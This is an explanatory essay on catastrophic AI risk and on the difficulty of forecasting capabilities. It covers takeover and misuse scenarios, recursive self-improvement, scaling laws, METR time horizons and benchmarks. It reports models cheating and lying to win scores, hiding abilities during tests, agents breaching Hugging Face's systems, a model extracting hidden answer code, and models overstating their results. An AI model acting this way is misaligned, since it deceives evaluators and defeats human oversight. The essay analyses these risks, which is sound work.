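There is evidence for the earlier steps, though nobody has seen an AI system become too powerful to stop. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The United Nations panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. It also found no scientific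 guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and a growing number of cases in which they have not. It added that current oversight does not reliably detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

Critics call the idea of a sudden AI takeover speculative. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, supports part of this complaint. Proponents typically argue from a few assumptions that catastrophe is the default outcome once somebody builds a superintelligence, without spelling out the physical steps. Chin's own step-by-step version relies on a fictional story.

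Defenders can reply that a beginner expects to lose to a chess grandmaster without knowing how. But that expectation comes from many past games, and humanity has no experience of competing with a superintelligence. Chin offers the Chilean coup of 1973 as a historical parallel. The armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende in a day, six months after his coalition had gained votes, and a military dictatorship ruled for the next 17 years. The coup shows that a government can lose control quickly and for a long time. However, the plotters already had an army, and an AI system would have to acquire its equivalent. The objection is therefore strong against confident predictions of a takeover, but weaker against the claim that developers are training systems they cannot reliably control.

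A second objection is that misbehaviour in tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Researchers often design tests to provoke bad behaviour, and a model that cheats in a contrived situation might never encounter a similar one at work, so tests may overstate how often models cheat in practice. Tests can also understate the risk because, as the United Nations panel warns, a model that recognises a test may temporarily hide a dangerous ability.

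People might also notice a dangerous system and intervene. When OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems during the test in July 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity three days after Hugging Face had reported the intrusion. OpenAI replied that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and that the test did not reflect its normal production environment (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

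Both sides can cite this case. People noticed the problem and the harm was small, but they noticed it only afterwards, and someone other than the developer noticed first. Discovering a problem late is tolerable as long as someone can still switch the system off. People concerned about loss of control argue that this may no longer be possible as systems become more capable, so past success in intervening late gives limited reassurance.

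### Christiano's warning

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique used to train modern chatbots by scoring their outputs according to people's judgements. He was speaking for himself, but he leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that looks for ways to make AI do what its creators want, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

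Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now. A president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die during a takeover or soon after. He sees some risk in the next six to 12 months, though much of the risk lies further off.

Christiano said that any probability given for an AI takeover is a subjective opinion, because there is no quantitative model of one and no set of similar past events. He thinks a takeover would be about 50% likely if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He expects them to be more careful than that, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic action by governments.

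Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports some sceptical reactions. Gizmodo recalled that in September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. It added that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, but considered it cynical to stop at that explanation. The September figure is compatible with the November warning, because a 15% chance of losing control of the world's affairs is high by any ordinary safety standard.

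A larger difficulty is that outsiders cannot check much of the evidence because, as Christiano complained, companies hold the key information. In an interview before the lectures, he said that incidents such as the one in July had caused only "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. He fears irreversible harm if similar behaviour appears in much more powerful systems trained on a wider range of tasks. His warning deserves attention from governments because he knows the field well, but it is an extrapolation from small incidents, not a measurement of the risk.

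### Misuse by people without expertise

People can misuse an AI that works as intended. Some destructive acts are rare partly because few people know how to carry them out. In 2001, for example, someone mailed anthrax spores to several US senators and other targets, killing five people and infecting 17 more. Investigators concluded that the attacker had specialist knowledge and access to sophisticated laboratory equipment. AI could make such knowledge more widely available.

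In a misuse scenario, a developer releases a model with a skill that is useful for both good and harm. A malicious person gets access to the model, evades its safeguards and uses it for the expertise they lack. They do the rest of the work themselves, and society's defences fail to contain the damage. Grey and Segerie argue that a single motivated person with AI could eventually do what once took a team of experts.

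The risk of an attack depends heavily on how many people are able to carry it out. Suppose 10,000 people have the necessary skill and one person in 100,000 would want to attack, so the expected number of attackers is 0.1. If AI gives the skill to 10 million people, the expected number rises to 100, and safeguards that stop 99% of attackers would still let one through. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that skill is the only obstacle and that the newly skilled people are as likely to be malicious as the original experts.

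To make a biological weapon, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practice as well as skill, and has to avoid being caught. As of September 2025, Chin knew of no credible claim that AI models were suggesting previously unknown ways to make such weapons. AI would instead provide "uplift", making existing steps easier. Study results differ on how much uplift chatbots give on their own, but Chin finds the risk clearer when people combine them with specialised biological design tools. The United Nations panel says only that advanced abilities "may allow" novices to misuse AI in biotechnology and other fields. The complaint that these scenarios are speculative is a strong one here, but nobody can wait for a successful attack to find out whether it is right.

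The evidence is much firmer for attacks on computers, which need no laboratory. The panel describes tests in spring 2026 in which advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in widely used video software, even though automated tools had run the code containing it five million times.

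The damage from a cyberattack depends on its target. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reportedly ruined 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, so software could break machinery before modern AI existed. A similar attack on a country's water or power supply would harm people who had never used AI.

Defenders can use the same abilities. The developers of the Firefox web browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, after they began to use advanced models, they fixed 423. AI companies also restricted access to their strongest models for finding such flaws, so that selected organisations could start repairs first. This helps defenders only if they install the repairs promptly.

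A developer's ability to notice misuse and intervene depends on how it releases the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The panel concludes that developers of open-weight models have almost no ability to prevent misuse, and that even the safeguards on closed models are currently insufficient.

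Finding a flaw is only part of an attack. The intruder who used AI against the Monterrey water utility reached its office network but not its pumps. The 2026 tests also show what models can do when experts run them, not what novices can achieve with them. The evidence supports concern about AI-assisted cyberattacks now, but only more cautious claims about novices using AI to cause mass casualties.

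### Slow accumulation and a final shock

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative route, AI systems cause local problems in several parts of society, and these problems spread and reinforce one another, even without a superintelligence or a mass murderer. For example, people who lose their jobs may become easier targets for propaganda, and a government that they no longer trust may respond with more surveillance. Each disruption leaves society less able to recover from the next.

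An infrastructure failure can become more dangerous when AI takes over operations and fewer people are left who can restore service by hand. Suppose a power company has 100 engineers who can restart the grid manually, and a large blackout requires 60 of them. As AI takes over, the company loses 5% of these engineers each year. After nine years it has 63 and can still recover from the blackout. After ten years it has just under 60 and cannot recover from the same blackout, even if the AI has become more reliable.

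Kasirzadeh's main scenario takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, forged media have made public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack disables power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People do not believe officials, governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

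The attack on the grids triggers the collapse because earlier damage has left societies unable to absorb it. An accidental common-cause failure could have the same effect. Infrastructure failures belong to both near-term and long-term risk because engineers understand the fault fairly well, but its consequences depend on how much society has weakened.

Sudden failures can follow years of gradual change. On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion in value. One large sell order set off further selling by automated trading programs, which had taken years to spread through the markets. Chin treats this "flash crash" as a precedent for a gradual loss of control. The precedent is imperfect because the market recovered the same day.

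The United Nations panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, so they make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. A country that relies on foreign models and data centres may lose practical control over how they work, and a supplier could pressure it by threatening to withdraw access. The panel warns that this concentration of power could enable authoritarian rule and undermine democratic accountability.

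The evidence on jobs is mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as a sign that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. If so, governments can influence how much damage accumulates.

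These figures show separate strains on society, but they do not show that the strains reinforce one another, which the accumulative argument requires. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need to test the idea with simulations and historical data, and leaves open how to set the thresholds beyond which a society cannot recover. Without those thresholds, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory.

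Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But while interconnection explains how damage spreads, it doesn't explain why the damage would be permanent. The pandemic did not cause an irreversible collapse, and the links that spread a crisis can also carry aid. The argument better supports a weaker version that Kasirzadeh also offers, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but people can eventually recover.

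On this route, people would probably notice much of the damage as it happened, since unemployment figures are public and the power company knows how many engineers it has. The damage would still be hard to prevent because each step benefits whoever takes it, as when the power company saves on salaries every year until the blackout. Chin adds that regulators cannot easily stop the problem at its source, because customers want AI that can do many kinds of work.

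### When AI does AI research

Each route gives people some time to respond, and AI could shorten that time by speeding up its own development. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues this on the grounds that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive work of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of people. AI's faster growth hardly matters while AI does a tiny share of research, but once its share rivals that of people, total research effort begins to grow at close to AI's rate.

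Suppose people contribute 100 units of research, growing by 5% a year, and AI contributes one unit, growing tenfold a year. The total rises from 101 units to 115 after one year, 210 after two and 1,116 after three. It grows by 14% in the first year and more than 400% in the third, so early growth is a poor guide to later growth. If some of this research goes into improving AI, the better systems can do still more research, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

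Faster progress would affect all three routes. Developers would have less time to study one system before building the next. Christiano expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to check other AI, though the checking system may itself be deceptive. New attacks could appear before defenders had fixed the flaws that older ones exploit. Jobs could disappear faster than workers could retrain.

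If AI sped up technological change, laws and institutions would not speed up to match. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the problem with a twentieth century that runs ten times faster, in which the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course. AI advisers might help governments think faster, but officials would still need time to understand the advice and agree on what to do.

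The argument requires AI to be able to do most of a researcher's job, including choosing questions and judging results. AI companies reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, according to the United Nations panel, but writing code is only part of research. On one benchmark of AI research engineering, agents outperformed people on tasks of up to two hours, but their success rates fell on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats these results as a minimum because models have improved since.

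Researchers also need computers to run experiments, so ten times as many AI researchers with the same number of chips could not run ten times as many large experiments. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano acknowledges that machine learning research is "messier" than mathematics and more constrained by a lack of computing power. But he says that AI produced more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than there had been in the previous decade, and that companies are investing heavily in doing the same for AI research.

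Finally, each improvement must make the next one easier by enough to keep the process going. If a 10% gain in research speed led to a further gain of 5 percentage points, then 2.5, and so on, the total would never exceed 20%. If each gain led to a slightly larger one, progress would accelerate until something such as the supply of chips or electricity limited it. Christiano said in November that over two months he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to about two thirds, though he based this on data he had little confidence in.

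## Why the growth of AI capabilities is hard to predict

Christiano's quick change of mind is typical of the field. Developers can forecast fairly accurately how well their next model will predict text, but they can infer little from this about which tasks it will be able to do. Grey and Segerie list unpredictability among the factors that worsen every kind of AI risk, because abilities often appear before anyone has prepared safeguards for them.

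### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. Its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p, which is 2.3 for a probability of 0.1 and 0 for a probability of 1. Developers average the loss over many tokens and adjust the model to reduce that average.

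In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a power law as developers use more computation:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, C₀ is a constant, and α is about 0.05. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of 11%. The next tenfold increase lowers it by another 11%. To halve the loss, a developer would need 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computation.

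Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since no model can predict every next word.

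These laws are useful to the companies that train models. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI describes predicting the finished model's loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. According to the blogger Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published a history of its models' perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) in November 2026 and proposed it as a way to track the pace of AI.

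But the loss is an average over every kind of text, so improvements in most individual skills are hard to see in it. Suppose one training token in 10,000 is the answer to a one-digit sum. A model that guesses evenly among the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 on those tokens, and a model that has learned to add has a loss of 0. Learning to add lowers the overall average by 0.00023, too little to notice on a graph. The same would be true of learning to find flaws in software, if few training texts required it.

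Scaling laws also assume that developers keep using the same methods, but developers keep changing them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these are equivalent to increasing computation more than tenfold a year. Improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and access to tools, may add another factor of three, according to an informal estimate from Anthropic. Even the growth of computation is uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year for 2022 to 2024.

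Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and developers reinforce the attempts that succeed. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl observed in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's gains in mathematics and science had mostly come without larger training runs. A forecaster who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed these gains, and they would not have triggered a law based only on size.

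### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities "emergent" if smaller models lack them and larger models have them, which means they can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. One example in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong as their training computation grew over several orders of magnitude, until the success rate jumped at 13 billion parameters. If abilities really appear this way, a developer could train a slightly larger model and get a dangerous skill without warning.

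Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied the next year in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, the model gets each digit right with the same probability, and its errors are independent. The chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability to the tenth power:

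| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When researchers give credit only for perfect answers to arithmetic problems, a model's score stays near zero until the model is already good at getting individual digits right, and then rises rapidly. Counting correct digits instead shows steady improvement throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a rule that does, the jump disappeared.

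This finding weakens the idea that models change suddenly on the inside, but it is less reassuring about safety. An attacker who needs ten steps to work in a row gains nothing from a model that gets nine right, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. A smooth measure gives warning only if evaluators already know which skill to measure and how.

Later research has not fully supported either side. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain value, even with smooth scoring. The same year, Schaeffer and other colleagues identified one reason multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast. These scores depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong answer as well as to the right one, and scaling laws don't cover the wrong answers.

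GPT-4 gave mixed evidence on whether capabilities can be predicted. OpenAI forecast its success on a set of programming problems quite well from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. On another task, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by its result, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 abruptly reversed the trend. Researchers can therefore often forecast a skill that they have a good test for, at least a short way ahead, but they cannot forecast skills that nobody has thought to test.

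### How time horizons work

A time horizon is an attempt to express an AI agent's general ability in one number that people can understand. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a stated success rate. The best-known estimates come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

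1. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt them, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time.
3. It gives the AI agent six attempts at each task and checks the results for cheating.
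4. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls from near 1 for very short tasks to near 0 for very long ones. One way to write it is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the agent should complete 89% of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 17% of 40-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be two hours.

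The eight hours in an eight-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, and agents are usually several times faster at the ones they complete. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do an employee's job for a day. METR's tasks are self-contained, and the professionals who set the times were new to them, so the times are closer to a new freelancer's than to an experienced employee's. The success rate also varies from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

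The United Nations panel cites research that found horizons on certain software tasks doubling every four to seven months. This sounds fairly precise, but small differences in a doubling time compound. Suppose the horizon starts at two hours and grows for three years:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 36 months | Horizon after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Four months | 9 | 1,024 hours |
| Seven months | About 5.1 | About 71 hours |

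At 40 hours a week, 71 hours is less than two weeks of work and 1,024 hours is about half a year. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 14, and both come from within the measured range. An estimate of what such agents might do to a power grid would include that uncertainty in addition to any about the grid itself.

The true rate may also lie outside the range. METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. At 89 days, a two-hour horizon would grow to about 10,000 hours in three years, or roughly five years of full-time work. Although most of the individual horizons stayed within their earlier margins of error, the modest revision to the tasks greatly changed the long-range forecast.

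### Where the measure breaks down

METR can estimate a model's horizon well only if the model fails many of the test tasks. By early 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the previous leader two months earlier, but the uncertainty range ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

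Cheating made the next estimate worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depends enormously on how METR treats such runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
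| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR didn't regard any of these figures as robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far ahead of its rivals partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was sensible, but an evaluator who relies on the trend could miss the first model that departs from it.

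METR released its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. To measure this, METR added much longer tasks. Paying people to do them all would be slow and expensive, so most of the human completion times are estimates.

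Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than real work. Errors in the human times would affect the horizons more than the growth rate. If every time were twice as long as it should be, correcting them would halve each horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged.

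METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without that assumption and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises steadily. A model's time horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means a straight line on METR's graph does not necessarily reflect a constant rate of progress.

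### Benchmarks that last about a year

Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, recalls that a decade earlier anyone could name simple things that people could do and AI could not, such as recognising an object in a photograph. Since then, AI has matched people on the long-standing image, speech and language benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare models. It has also beaten newer benchmarks, written to challenge experts, much sooner than their designers expected.

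| Benchmark | Content | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from over 100 fields | About 5%, January 2025 | About 25%, October 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Real freelance projects | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 |

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl give the scores for Humanity's Last Exam. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra achieved the FrontierMath result and also solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved. That result comes from a revised version of the test, so the two scores are not perfectly comparable, but no revision could explain a difference that large. Epoch AI, the research group that runs FrontierMath, declared the tier saturated, meaning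 it can no longer distinguish between the best models.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects at least as well as the human professionals whom clients had paid to do them. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5, so a single new model roughly doubled the score.

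AI systems had similar scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 and the Remote Labor Index when the two benchmarks began. About a year later, they had almost finished one and were failing most of the other. A low score shows that a model can't yet do the work, but not how close it is. In the arithmetic example, the model scored 11% even though it already got most digits right. A score near 100% doesn't show how much further a model could improve.

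### Uneven progress

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can in mathematics and much of programming. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research topic. AI has improved faster at the first kind of task than at the second.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's staff scored the tests. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these tasks to establish a trend.

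*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a similar weakness. Epoch AI gave models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and their results are hard to interpret because they already knew of the human method. Inventing a method is closer to a researcher's work than solving a set problem, so this test is better evidence of whether AI can improve itself than a mathematics score is.

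Companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that required code for serving models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis.

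These figures show fast improvement from a much lower level than METR's. An agent that completes 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours has a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, while METR puts the best models at about a week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the comparison at an 80% success rate and calculates that the horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates in the style of METR's graph are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

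Part of that gap comes from how METR measures human time. Naam notes that an expert who knows the field might be up to ten times faster than the programmers METR hired. A tenfold difference would shrink the 33-fold gap at OpenAI to about threefold. Researchers may also hand over harder work as their tools improve, which would hold down the success rate even as the agents got better.

The growth rate is more important than the size of the gap. If AI improved as fast on real work as on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months, or five doublings of 3.6 months each. Naam argues that the delay is lengthening, because between June and October the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly than forecast. Four months of data from one company is too little to settle this, but the argument is a good reason not to read METR's graph as a schedule for automating jobs.

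### What public tests miss

Public tests usually measure less than a model's full capability, for reasons that also make progress harder to forecast.

A model can gain abilities after its developer has finished training it. Before each evaluation, METR chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, and adjusts it on practice tasks, but someone else may later build a better one. A better scaffold can let a model that could only write commands run them, read the error messages and try again, without any change to the model itself.

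Longer computation has a similar effect. Suppose a model finds a working solution in 10% of its attempts, and a program can check each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. A tester who allows only one attempt would therefore greatly underestimate what a user with a larger budget could do with the model. Extra attempts don't always help, though. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and when no program can check the answers, someone still has to pick the good solution out of the 50.

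The public also sees only the models that companies choose to release. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data to see whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that the data covered three internal models better than any the public had seen. METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of its own AI.

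Including unreleased models changed the apparent trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's calculation on the same company index gave 1.9 (margin 1.5 to 2.8) because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi goes further and argues that someone with only the public models could reasonably have seen one unusual jump and otherwise no change of pace.

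This evidence has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful evidence from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI is strongest, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, but METR is confident that extra computing power is not the cause. Better unreleased models certainly exist, so any forecast based on public results is out of date from the start.

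### The forecasting record

Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores one year ahead. They predicted that the best model would score 12.7% on competition mathematics problems, but it scored 50.3% (Steinhardt, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, 2022). On a broad test of knowledge, they predicted 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%. However, progress was slower than they predicted on a test of how well image recognition resists deliberate interference.

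A larger study had the same result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, when AI would pass various milestones. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compared their forecasts with what happened. On four AI benchmarks, the specialists had given an average probability of 24.6% to the actual outcomes, and the superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

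Full-time AI evaluators have made similar mistakes. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, had forecast that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one in five chance of more than 40. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours. Cotra then raised the forecast to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but doubted that METR could build tasks to measure a horizon that long. The November figure of about a working week lies between the two forecasts, but METR had changed its tasks by then, so it is hard to say which was closer.

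These studies can't show that forecasters always underestimate AI, because researchers tend to pick benchmarks in areas where they expect progress. Forecasts about jobs have often overestimated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. The *AI 2027* scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, has been wrong in both directions. Naam points out that in the scenario, AI could by now complete tasks that take people months, which is well beyond METR's latest estimate. Yet Zvi calculates that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario.

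Long-range forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

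Current forecasts still differ widely. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation, but also about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly and surpass every human expert before 2029.

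Patel changed position largely because AI advanced rapidly in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. The forecast therefore depends on whether that progress carries over to research that is harder to check. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such research to remain difficult to establish.

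## Why risk assessment falls behind a changing system

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will gain particular abilities, but regulators and companies have to decide now which systems are safe enough to use. The usual method for making these decisions comes from engineering and works best on machines that do not change.

### Probability times severity

An assessor lists the hazards, estimates the probability and severity of each, multiplies the two to get an expected loss, and compares the result with the level the organisation will tolerate. If the loss is too high, the organisation adds a safeguard and the assessor recalculates.

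Suppose a water company has run 50 identical pump controllers for ten years, and controllers have failed 25 times, cutting off customers each time. That is 25 failures in 500 controller-years, or a 5% chance of failure a year for each controller. If each failure costs £200,000, the expected loss is £10,000 a year per controller. The company will tolerate only £2,000, so it fits every pump with a float switch that catches nine failures in ten, which reduces the expected loss to £1,000.

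This calculation needs a system that stays the same, enough failures to count, and an assessor who knows how people will use the system. Many AI risks lack at least one of these:

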